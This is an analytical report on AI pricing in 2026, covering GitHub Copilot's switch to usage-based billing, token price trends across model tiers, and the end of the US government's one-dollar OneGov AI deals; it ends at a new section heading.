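In April 2026 Anthropic also stopped letting subscriptions cover third-party agents such as OpenClaw, so subscribers had to pay separately to run them. Charging separately for automated use makes commercial sense because flat-rate plans depend on most subscribers leaving most of their allowance unused. Someone who reads each answer before asking the next question uses a limited number of tokens in a day, while an automated program can run continuously and use the whole allowance.

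That month Anthropic also appeared to be removing Claude Code from its $20 plan. Willison (2026), in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, described brief confusion over whether the tool would require a $100 plan, which ended with Anthropic leaving access unchanged. He noted that Anthropic, unlike GitHub, had made no official announcement.

Anthropic next planned to charge subscribers separately for an expensive new model, Claude Fable 5. Its list price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about double that of Opus 4.8. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June 2026 and then charge for it by use, unless it found more capacity. Anthropic suspended the model within days of its launch, after the US government intervened on national security grounds, so the change did not take effect as planned.

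### GitHub Copilot, April to October 2026

The best-documented repricing is that of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, published the old terms, the new terms and its reasons for the change.

Under the old terms, each plan included a monthly allowance of "premium requests". A multiplier made requests to expensive models count for more, but a quick question and a coding session lasting hours could use the same number of requests. Customers who used up their allowance could carry on with a cheaper model.

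On 20 April 2026 GitHub stopped accepting new customers for its individual Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, tightened token limits, and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 Pro plan. It explained that a handful of requests now commonly cost it more than a month's fee. Customers could cancel and get a refund until 20 May.

GitHub was turning away new subscribers and refunding existing ones, which sellers rarely do with profitable customers. That is better evidence of a loss than its statements about costs, since a company about to raise prices has reason to stress them. A shortage of computing capacity could also explain the pause on new subscriptions, and GitHub did say that service would get worse for everyone without it. Under either explanation, GitHub didn't want more customers on the old terms.

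A week later, GitHub (2026) announced the replacement in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*. *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) dates the announcement to 27 April. From 1 June, every plan would include a monthly credit, and each task would draw on it according to the tokens used, at the chosen model's API list price. Simple code completions would stay free. Customers who ran out of credit would have to pay more or stop, where previously they had been moved to a cheaper model. GitHub wrote that it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" and called the old pricing "no longer sustainable".

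The fees again stayed the same, and the credit changed twice within five months.

| Copilot plan | Monthly fee | Credit announced in April | Credit from June | Credit from September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 | $70 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | $30 | $19 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | $70 | $39 |

Before the new system started, GitHub raised the credit included in individual plans as a concession to customers who had asked whether it would last the month. It also added a Max plan for people with sustained heavy use. For businesses, the extra credit was a three-month promotion. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) pointed out that when the promotion ended on 31 August, companies got 37% to 44% less credit for the same fee.

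That fall can raise a bill sharply even though list prices have not changed. A firm with 100 Business seats paid $1,900 a month over the summer and could use $3,000 of credit. If its staff used all of that credit each month and kept up the same usage in September, it would have paid $1,900 for the seats and $1,100 for the extra use, or 58% more. For a firm with 100 Enterprise seats, the same pattern would have raised the bill from $3,900 to $7,000, or 79%.

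The change affected some customers much more than others because they ran long tasks. At the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 1.4 cents, so $19 buys about 1,350 of them. An agent that reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 100,000 costs $10, so $19 buys fewer than two such sessions. Discounts for rereading stored text would lower the cost, but the gap would still be very large. Some users told the French site Developpez.com, in *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, that they had used up their monthly credit in a day.

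GitHub gave companies some protection by letting staff share a pool of credit. Heavy users could draw on what their colleagues left unused, much as light users had offset heavy ones across the whole customer base under the old system. GitHub also let administrators set a spending limit for each user from 1 June. It began readmitting individual subscribers on 17 June, but new business customers who paid by card had to wait until September. From October, GitHub charged businesses for their seats in advance if they paid by card or PayPal.

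Copilot's credits are valued at list prices, but that doesn't show whether the service still runs below cost. Pro+ subscribers still get a 44% discount, paying $39 for $70 of use, and GitHub could lose money on them if it pays Anthropic close to list price for the tokens. Business customers have lost their discount and now pay list price for everything beyond free completions, so GitHub is unlikely to lose money on them.

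### Who gains from more use

The new billing methods also changed providers' incentives. A provider charging a flat fee earns most from subscribers who hardly use the service, while one that bills by usage earns more when customers use more tokens or more expensive ones.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, argued in May 2026 that Anthropic has an incentive to steer businesses to expensive models where cheaper ones would do, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The incentive is real, though a provider that acted on it too often would lose customers to rivals.

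From 28 September, GitHub Copilot's automatic review of new code ran at a "Balanced" level of effort by default instead of "Lite". Administrators who preferred the lighter setting had to select it beforehand. GitHub may well have thought the reviews would be better, but under the new terms customers pay for any extra tokens, which GitHub would have paid for under the old ones.

### What companies did when their bills rose

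The most dramatic report is one of the least certain, because the amount rests on one person's account. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and TechSpot added that the company had failed to limit its employees' access. Neither publication named the company. Anthropic's total revenue averaged about $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026 and $3.9 billion in the second, so this one customer would have supplied between an eighth and a third of it. That is possible, but it would take a very large company with very poor oversight of its spending.

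Overspending on a smaller scale was common enough that sellers acknowledged it. On the day Anthropic filed its first papers for a stock market listing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The same article cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey helps explain why finance departments objected to the bills, but it doesn't show that repricing had raised them, since companies were also using far more tokens.

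Meta is the clearest case of a large company rationing its staff's AI use. In a memo to about 6,000 employees, Meta warned of an "exponential increase" in use, according to the consultancy SmarterX. It plans to introduce token budgets in 2027, along with a dashboard called AI Gateway, and wants staff to use its own coding assistant, MetaCode. TechSpot also reports that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had pulled back from internal campaigns that encouraged heavy use. All three could afford the bills, and two of them sell AI computing, so cost control seems to have become ordinary management there rather than a sign of distress.

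Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant, went further. Its founder, Flo Crivello, announced that it had moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, and had saved millions of dollars. TechSpot describes the new model as comparable to Claude Sonnet for this purpose. The savings are Crivello's own claim, but customers could easily notice a change of model. Lindy was buying tokens for its product, so it was reacting to the size of its API bill, not to the end of a flat-rate plan.

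Other companies seem to have taken the same route for part of their work. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reported that firms were turning to Chinese and open-weight models to make their budgets last. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, published by Ramp, listed platforms that host such models among the fastest-growing suppliers in Ramp's spending data. Spending data is better evidence than announcements, but a supplier can grow very fast from a small base while the leading developers keep nearly all of the business.

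Many companies kept the expensive model for difficult tasks and sent routine ones to a cheap model. *The Wall Street Journal* found that this could cut costs by up to 95%, according to TechSpot. The saving depends on how much of the work is routine. If the cheap model costs a twentieth as much per token and handles 60% of a firm's tokens, the bill falls by 57%, and it falls by 95% only if the cheap model handles all of them.

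Repricing raised the cost of heavy use, but most light users of Copilot or Claude saw no increase, so the forecast in The Point's *The cost of using AI is about to skyrocket* (2026) is too broad. The article, published by an Australian think tank, predicts that customers will bear more of OpenAI's costs as usage-based billing spreads. It supports its forecast with an estimate that OpenAI incurs about two dollars of cost for each dollar of revenue, but much of that cost doesn't come from serving paying customers. The companies with the biggest increases had built long automated tasks into their daily work while a flat fee hid the cost. Those that said how they responded either rationed these tasks or ran them on a cheaper model.

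## Are AI prices rising or falling?

In June 2026 GitHub started charging Copilot users for tokens that a flat fee used to cover, and at the end of July OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80%. People who disagree about whether AI is getting more expensive are often measuring different things. The cost of doing a given task to a given standard has been falling by roughly 80 to 90% a year, while the list price of the best model on sale has gone both up and down. An institution's total bill has often risen even while prices fell, because it also depends on usage.

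### How a bill rises while prices fall

A customer's bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose a town council uses Halyard, the invented provider, to answer 1,000 planning enquiries a month. Each answer takes 20,000 tokens at $10 per million, so the council pays $200 a month. A year later Halyard has halved its price to $5, but the council now uses an agent that reads the planning file, checks the rules and drafts a reply, which takes 200,000 tokens per enquiry. The monthly bill has risen fivefold to $1,000 because each enquiry uses ten times as many tokens at half the price. Halyard would have had to cut its price by 90% to keep the bill at $200.

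A company's AI bill can rise when its pricing plan changes, even if its work stays the same. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*, describes Pylon, a customer-support software company whose annual Anthropic bill was on course to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million once it passed 150 seats. It would then have to pay API rates for tokens that its old plan had included.

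### What a fixed level of ability costs

To measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, researchers have to hold its ability constant. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) does this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for that model, then compares models with similar scores between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting tokens as well as prices keeps a model with cheap tokens but very long answers from looking cheaper than it was.

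Among the models that offered the best value when released, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on hard science questions and twelvefold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repairs was also about fivefold, but it rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. The cost of the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell 1.7-fold. An institution that uses AI for simple work, such as sorting emails, should probably expect savings closer to the low end.

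Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms, meaning models and software that need less computation for the same result, and about a 1.4-fold fall to cheaper hardware. They based these estimates on open-weight models, whose prices should be close to cost, and attribute the faster fall in other models' prices to competition. Their breakdown is evidence against subsidies as the explanation for the trend. A subsidy can explain a low price, but it would have to keep growing to explain why prices fall every year.

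Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar estimate, a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. An older Epoch AI estimate, which people still quote, put the fall at 9- to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers it weak evidence, partly because it left out the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

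Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model scored best rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price per token falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much as before, even though last year's best result has become cheaper.

### How fast token prices fell in each tier

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied list prices without holding ability constant. The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Du collected 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026, along with the prices of 318 models on the marketplace OpenRouter on 28 March 2026. For the trend, Du sorted the well-known models into three tiers by their input price and fitted a curve to each tier:

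price after t years = starting price × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of decline, and the half-life, the time a price takes to halve, is ln 2 ÷ λ.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Fall per year | Variation explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

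The flagship estimate is close to meaningless, as Du acknowledges, because time explains almost none of the variation among its 12 prices. The other two fits are also loose. Defining the tiers by price is another problem, because a model line that becomes cheap enough drops into the tier below and no longer lowers the average of the tier it left. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would count as a mid-tier model at $4.

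These rates are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues mainly because a new model is usually better than an older one at the same price. A buyer who pays $2 per million tokens every year sees no fall in price but gets a much more capable model.

Du also found that the decline sped up around May 2024, when OpenAI priced GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Du tested every possible date and reported the one with the strongest result, which makes the break look more certain than it is. The explanation that competition began to push prices down faster is still plausible.

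### The list price of the best models

The table lists the input price per million tokens of each developer's main flagship model. The earlier prices come from Du, from Price Per Token's *Gemini 2.5 Pro API Pricing 2026* (2026) and from a May 2026 blog post by the investor Tunguz. The later prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026).

| Developer | Mid-2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
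|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2 (GPT-4.1) | $5 (GPT-5.5) | $10 (GPT-6 Astra) | $8 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | $1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | $2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $2 (Gemini 4 Argon) | $4 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Anthropic | $15 (Claude Opus 4) | $5 (Claude Opus 4.7) | $10 (Claude Fable 5.1) | $8 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

OpenAI's flagship price fell from $30 in 2023 to $2 in 2025 and then rose. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as its predecessor, and GPT-6 Astra then doubled the input price again. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output and scheduled both to double on 1 December. Anthropic cut its top price by two thirds, then introduced the more expensive Fable line above Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 for input and $40 for output, the same as OpenAI's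 GPT-6.2 Astra.

The trend depends on which model counts as the best. In early 2025 OpenAI also sold GPT-4.5 for $75 and o1-pro for $150, and today's $8 is far lower. Most customers also don't need the top model. For everyday coding and office work, Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5, which is half the price of Fable 5.2.

### Why a lower list price can mean a higher cost

Developers can change how many tokens a text contains without changing the price of a token. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and warned that it may produce up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Opus 4.7 had the same $5 input price as Opus 4.6, so the same document could cost up to 35% more to process. Opus 5.5's list price is 20% below Opus 4.6's, but with 35% more tokens, a document that cost $5 on Opus 4.6 would cost $5.40 on Opus 5.5.

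Many models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The customer may never see this text but pays for it at the output rate (Adi, 2026, *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*). *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost of the median run with reasoning switched on. On one set of science questions, raising GPT-5.5 from "high" to "xhigh" effort increased that share from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the questions and answers stayed the same length, each question cost about 60% more. Such increases in effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

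A model with a lower list price can cost more to use. Suppose one model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, while another costs $5 per million and uses 6,000. The task costs 2 cents with the first and 3 cents with the second. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) summarises results from Chen and colleagues, who found that ranking models by list price gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons. They attributed this to differences in the amount of reasoning and, for agents, to extra steps and longer histories.

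The same effect can favour an expensive model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra needs fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowers the cost per task. At launch, according to Willison (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output. Astra, at $10 and $50, would cost the same per task if it used half as many input tokens and 40% fewer output tokens. That is possible, but token use will vary by task, so a buyer has to run its own work through both models to compare their costs.

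### The price cuts of 2026

Consumer prices fell first. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google cut its entry-level US AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, after cutting its top plan from $250 to $200.

On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and left the price of Sol unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency. OpenAI used Sol to rewrite some of its serving software, which helped lower serving costs by 20%, and to run experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together these gains would lower costs by about 30% if they don't overlap, which covers Terra's price cut but is far less than Luna's. The rest must have come from improvements that OpenAI didn't quantify, from its margin,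 or from both. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 by half in September, from $2 for input and $10 for output to $3 and $15. It dropped the plan less than two weeks after OpenAI's price cuts, The Stack reported. By late August OpenAI was also selling Sol at a promotional $4 and $20. When that offer expired on 30 November, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol already cost half as much. According to OpenAI, Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, launched at $0.10 and $0.50, compared with $1 and $6 for Luna at launch.

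For agents, the autumn price cuts were larger than the headline figures. Providers charge a separate, much lower rate for text that agents reread from storage. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut its ordinary rates by 20% but its rate for stored input by 60%, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. For a coding session in which an agent reads 2 million tokens, 90% of them from storage, and writes 100,000, the cost falls from $8.80 to $6.32, or 28%, excluding the fee for storing the text.

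The average price businesses paid for AI fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, according to Ramp spending data reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramp's economist attributes this both to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. The leading models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. The 1% of companies that spend most on AI also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

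Price cuts and discounts had a modest effect on Anthropic's revenue, which still rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter. Nolan reported that they cost Anthropic roughly $600 million, about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. In Ramp's data, the price businesses paid Anthropic fell much more steeply, by 22% between the start of August and early September. Ramp counts only its own customers, and its average also falls when they move to a cheaper Claude model. The $600 million doesn't appear to include the effect of such moves.

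### Will prices rise or fall from here?

One forecast is that prices will rise once investors want profits. Tunguz argued in May 2026 that developers cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight and margins matter. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached the stage of raising prices, because spending on data centres was setting records. Google's price increase in December and OpenAI's doubling of its flagship price in April fit this account, but the cuts that OpenAI and Anthropic made in between do not.

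A shortage of computing power could raise prices even if investors were patient. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Demand can grow much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers was recently doubling about every month. The premium Anthropic paid for short-notice computing in the third quarter suggests supply was already tight.

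The opposing forecast is that competition and efficiency will keep prices falling. The venture capital firm a16z wrote in 2024 that the decline had several independent causes, so it could continue even if one of them stalled. Competition has also brought down high prices quickly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 in late 2024, and DeepSeek offered its own, R1, for $0.55 early the next year. Du concludes that o1's higher price reflected market power, not cost. DeepSeek's published cost figures support that conclusion over the possibility that it was selling R1 at a loss.

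Open-weight models can hold prices down even when few companies use them. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, but many more could switch if prices rose. Epoch AI found that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is similar elsewhere, a developer that raised prices for models with last year's abilities would soon face competitors offering the same abilities at close to cost.

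Epoch AI also gives reasons why the decline might slow. Models below a certain size may never handle general agent work, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. These imitation-trained models also do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the savings customers get.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the pressure to raise prices is strongest for the newest models. If the cost of providing a given ability falls fivefold in a year and a provider doubles its price relative to cost, customers still pay 60% less. For work that last year's models do well enough, only a severe shortage would make prices rise for long. An institution that always wants the newest model has much less protection from price increases. But even older models can become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that when a model's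 lowest price rose, it was usually because a cheap host had stopped offering it.

The best early sign of a lasting rise in AI prices would be independent hosts charging more for models they already offer, most likely because chips, power or credit had become more expensive. If hosts' prices kept falling, or developers cut prices while their margins held steady, that would support the forecast of cheaper AI. If developers' margins shrank with each cut, shareholders would be paying for the cuts and might not do so for long.

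OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast, its fastest service for GPT-6.2 models, and plans to raise that to six times in March 2027. If OpenAI and Google keep their higher prices without losing customers, they have more pricing power than Anthropic seemed to have with Sonnet 5. Anthropic buys some computing capacity at a premium on short notice and expects to replace it with cheaper long-term contracts. If short-notice computing still carries a premium after those contracts begin, chips and power are still scarce.

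## What happened when the US government bought AI for a dollar?

In August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to supply their AI assistants to US federal agencies for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, negotiated the deals under OneGov, a programme meant to have the government buy as a single customer. By the end of October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced the dollar price with a charge per token, while Google still offered its original price. GitHub had also switched Copilot to per-token charges that June.

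The one-dollar deals were more plainly priced below cost than any other widely used AI product. Each dollar covered a whole agency, but one busy employee could use a dollar's worth of computing in a week or two.

### What a dollar bought

Before the deals, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, for $191 per user per year. A GSA spokesperson explained in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. From 6 August 2025, the price was $1 for the whole agency, whatever its size. The offer lasted a year, and OpenAI would also allow unlimited use of its advanced models for an additional 60 days, according to GSA (2025).

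Anthropic matched the price on 12 August. Its offer ran for up to a year and, according to GSA (2025), extended to Congress and the courts, while OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described a deal for the executive branch. Google undercut both on 21 August, at $0.47 per agency. According to GSA (2025), its offer included a wider set of tools, including search across an agency's own files, image and video generation, ready-made agents, and software for staff to build their own. On the announced terms, an agency could have bought all three products for $2.47.

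OpenAI's $1 offer covered the chatbot but not the API, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT To US Federal Agencies for $1 a Year* noted. An agency that wanted to connect a GPT model to its own software, for example to sort benefit claims, had to pay separately. Agencies had no obligation to renew.

Some of the terms are unclear. GSA announced Anthropic's price as $1 per agency, but a year later its website listed $1 per seat, according to *Beyond the $1 AI era* (Cesario, Leffler and Wang), an article from Datadog, which sells software for tracking such costs. An agency of 10,000 people would pay $1 under the first price and $10,000 under the second, though neither would come close to covering the cost of the service. GSA described Google's offer as valid through 2026, while *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), published by the reseller Carahsoft, gave 30 September 2026 as the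 last day to order and said the promotional price would last 12 months.

### What agencies did with the assistants

The deals came while federal agencies were losing staff. That month, Nextgov reported that the administration hoped AI could mitigate the losses, according to Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer. Those employees were leaving before most agencies had the assistants, so the low price can't have caused them to leave, though it may have made later cuts easier to accept.

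Agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making AI available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. That is roughly the size of the civilian workforce and the active-duty military combined, and it counts everyone with access, whether or not they used it. OpenAI reported over a million users, but that figure includes state and local government.

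Federal use of AI was already growing fast. GAO (2026), the office that audits federal spending for Congress, found that agencies more than doubled their use between 2023 and 2024. It also found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had set no requirement for it, which leaves an agency with nothing to measure the product against. Brookings, a think tank, counted 489 new federal contracts mentioning AI between January 2022 and September 2023, and 1,743 from then until March 2026. Much of that rise, from about 24 a month to 58, probably had nothing to do with OneGov.

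It is much harder to establish whether any agency rebuilt a service around the assistants. Counts of orders and accounts would be the same whether staff used ChatGPT to tidy up emails or to decide claims. Laura Stanton, the official running GSA's purchasing arm, said in September 2026 that agencies were increasingly integrating AI into their regular operations, but she gave no examples. In the same GSA announcement, she described the original deals as a way for agencies to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. OpenAI's one-dollar deal excluded the API, so it was better suited to helping individual employees than to replacing the systems behind a service. Google's bundle included tools for building agents, which made it more suitable for replacing those systems.

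The better-supported worry is about habit. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that low introductory prices make adoption look cheap, while the costs of dependence come later. She worries that people will resist changing tools, even if nothing technical stops them. She told a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account. FedScoop also cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved. An agency that let its subscription lapse to save money might therefore find its staff pasting official documents into personal accounts.

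### The end of the offers

Barbaccia told FedScoop in December 2025 that he didn't expect the renewal price to be $1. He hoped the companies would show agencies their usage, the computing cost and the overhead, and then agree on a price. But weeks before the offers expired on 30 September 2026, agencies still had no public renewal price to plan around. Carahsoft said on its Gemini page only that customers would have to renew at a price per user.

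OpenAI's new terms, announced on 10 September, run for 27 months from 1 October. Agencies get 50% off token-based use of ChatGPT models, with no minimum order and no platform fee. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month.

Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month. Robles (2026) described the price as $1 per user in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*. On 27 October, Anthropic switched to a 40% discount on tokens, also with no minimum, despite a legal battle with the Pentagon. Google's offer, already extended once, lapsed on Sunday 15 November. Two days later, GSA's website showed a second extension, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

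| Provider | Offer in August 2025 | Offer after the changes | New offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off tokens, no licence fee | 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off tokens | Not announced |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | Original offer extended | 28 February 2027 |

If Google's 12-month term still applies, an agency that orders in February 2027 will pay 47 cents until early 2028.

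Agencies had very little time to plan. OpenAI's customers learned the new terms 20 days before the old ones ended, Anthropic's learned them four days before, and Google's learned of the second extension two days after the offer had lapsed. Short notice is harder for a federal agency to handle than for a business, because an agency generally can't spend more than Congress has appropriated for it.

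Federal purchasing rules use the term "buying-in" for selling below cost to win a contract and recovering the loss through inflated follow-on prices. Tillipman invoked those rules and predicted that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". So far she looks too pessimistic about the price. OpenAI offered agencies half price with no commitment. Agencies had three similar products, and any company that charged full price would have been competing with Google at 47 cents. She may still be right about 2029, when agencies will have had more than three years to form habits.

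The new prices probably aren't below the cost of serving the models. OpenAI charges half its list price, which covers that cost if its margin at list price is above 50%. Anthropic needs a margin of only 40%. Rolfes and SemiAnalysis both put Anthropic's margin at around 70%, but OpenAI's is less certain.

GSA described OpenAI's terms as more than two years of stable pricing, but the announced terms fix only the percentage of the list price that agencies pay. The list price of OpenAI's flagship model doubled twice in 2026 and then fell by a fifth, so the price for an agency paying half of it would have changed each time. The announcement also does not include the kind of cost breakdown that Barbaccia had hoped for.

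### One agency's bill

Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each ask a chatbot 1,000 questions a year, about four per working day. Each question uses 4,000 input tokens, including attached text and earlier messages, and 1,500 output tokens, including hidden reasoning. The agency always uses GPT-6.2 Astra, which lists at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and pays half of that. One question then costs

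4,000 × $4 per million + 1,500 × $20 per million = $0.016 + $0.030 = $0.046

and 10 million questions cost $460,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Annual bill |
|---|---|
| $191 per user, before August 2025 | $1,910,000 |
| OneGov promotion | $1 |
| Half-price tokens, chat only | $460,000 |
| Half-price tokens, with agents doing one task in ten | $644,000 to $1,794,000 |
| Full-price tokens and a $15 monthly licence, chat only | $2,720,000 |

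The agency's bill rises from $1 to $460,000, which is a repricing shock. But the new bill is about a quarter of what the agency would have paid for the same number of people before the promotion. An agency that never held licences will notice the increase, while one that used to pay $191 a head may be more interested in the saving.

With Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same list price, the 40% discount brings the bill to $552,000. The choice of model affects the bill far more than the choice of supplier. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, lists at an eightieth of Astra's price, so the same questions would cost $5,750. Luna would be good enough for a lot of office work, but employees tend to pick the best model available when they don't see the bill.

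The range for agents uses a multiplier from the consultancy McKinsey, whose October 2026 report, *The next phase of government AI economics*, warned that "subsidized AI pilots are expiring as usage explodes". According to a summary of the report in *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026), the $1 arrangements will gradually end through 2027, just as agencies adopt agents that use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a simple chatbot query. If agents took over a tenth of the example agency's tasks, its bill would rise by 40% at the low end and nearly quadruple at the high end.

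McKinsey advises agencies to forecast their spending at post-subsidy prices and to set hard limits before the subsidies end. That seems right, but agencies also have to guess how much of their work will move to agents, which is harder than forecasting the price per token. Blake goes further and writes that the major providers lose money on every query, but Anthropic's accounts contradict this.

Usage-based billing also makes spending harder to control. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the research firm Gartner's view that customers struggle to predict these bills because vendors don't clearly explain how they count tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, adds that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Agencies had no reason to identify those users under the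 promotion.

The last row of the table assumes that OpenAI ends both the token discount and the licence fee waiver when the agreement expires on 31 December 2028. Tokens would then cost $920,000 at full price, and the licence fee would add $1.8 million. For an agency whose staff only use AI to chat, the waiver is worth more than the discount, so it is the more important term at the next renewal.

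### Did the deals save $1.6 billion?

GSA's reported savings from OneGov passed $1.6 billion in August 2026, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026). By September GSA put the total at $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million employees. GSA announced these totals without showing how it calculated them.

The AI figure works out to $400 per employee. ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user, so GSA must have used higher list prices, counted more than one product for the same person, or both. GSA's total also covers AI agreements beyond the three described here. How much the government saved depends mostly on what agencies would have bought without the deals.

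| What agencies would have bought at $191 a licence | Saving over a year |
|---|---|
| Two licences for each of 3.5 million employees | $1,337 million |
| One licence for each of 3.5 million employees | $669 million |
| One licence for each of a million users | $191 million |
| One licence for each tenth employee | $67 million |

The first row comes close to GSA's figure, which may be a coincidence. But it assumes that agencies would have paid for two chatbots for every employee, including the many who don't work at a desk. No government would have done that, and agencies didn't save money on licences they wouldn't have bought. A saving in the range of the last two rows seems more plausible as a figure to compare with an actual budget, although the number of licences agencies would have bought is a guess.

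The deals also cost the sellers much less than $1.4 billion. If serving costs 30% of list price, each question in the example costs OpenAI 2.8 cents, and a million users asking 1,000 questions each per year cost it about $28 million. For about 0.2% of the $13 billion it earned in 2025, OpenAI introduced its product to a very large employer and got the government to announce a saving many times larger. This estimate leaves out training, support and lost sales to agencies that would have paid $191, but it suggests that OpenAI could have kept the dollar price for years. The price probably ended because OpenAI chose to start charging more, not because it had run out of money to fund the deal.

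### Microsoft's free security upgrade

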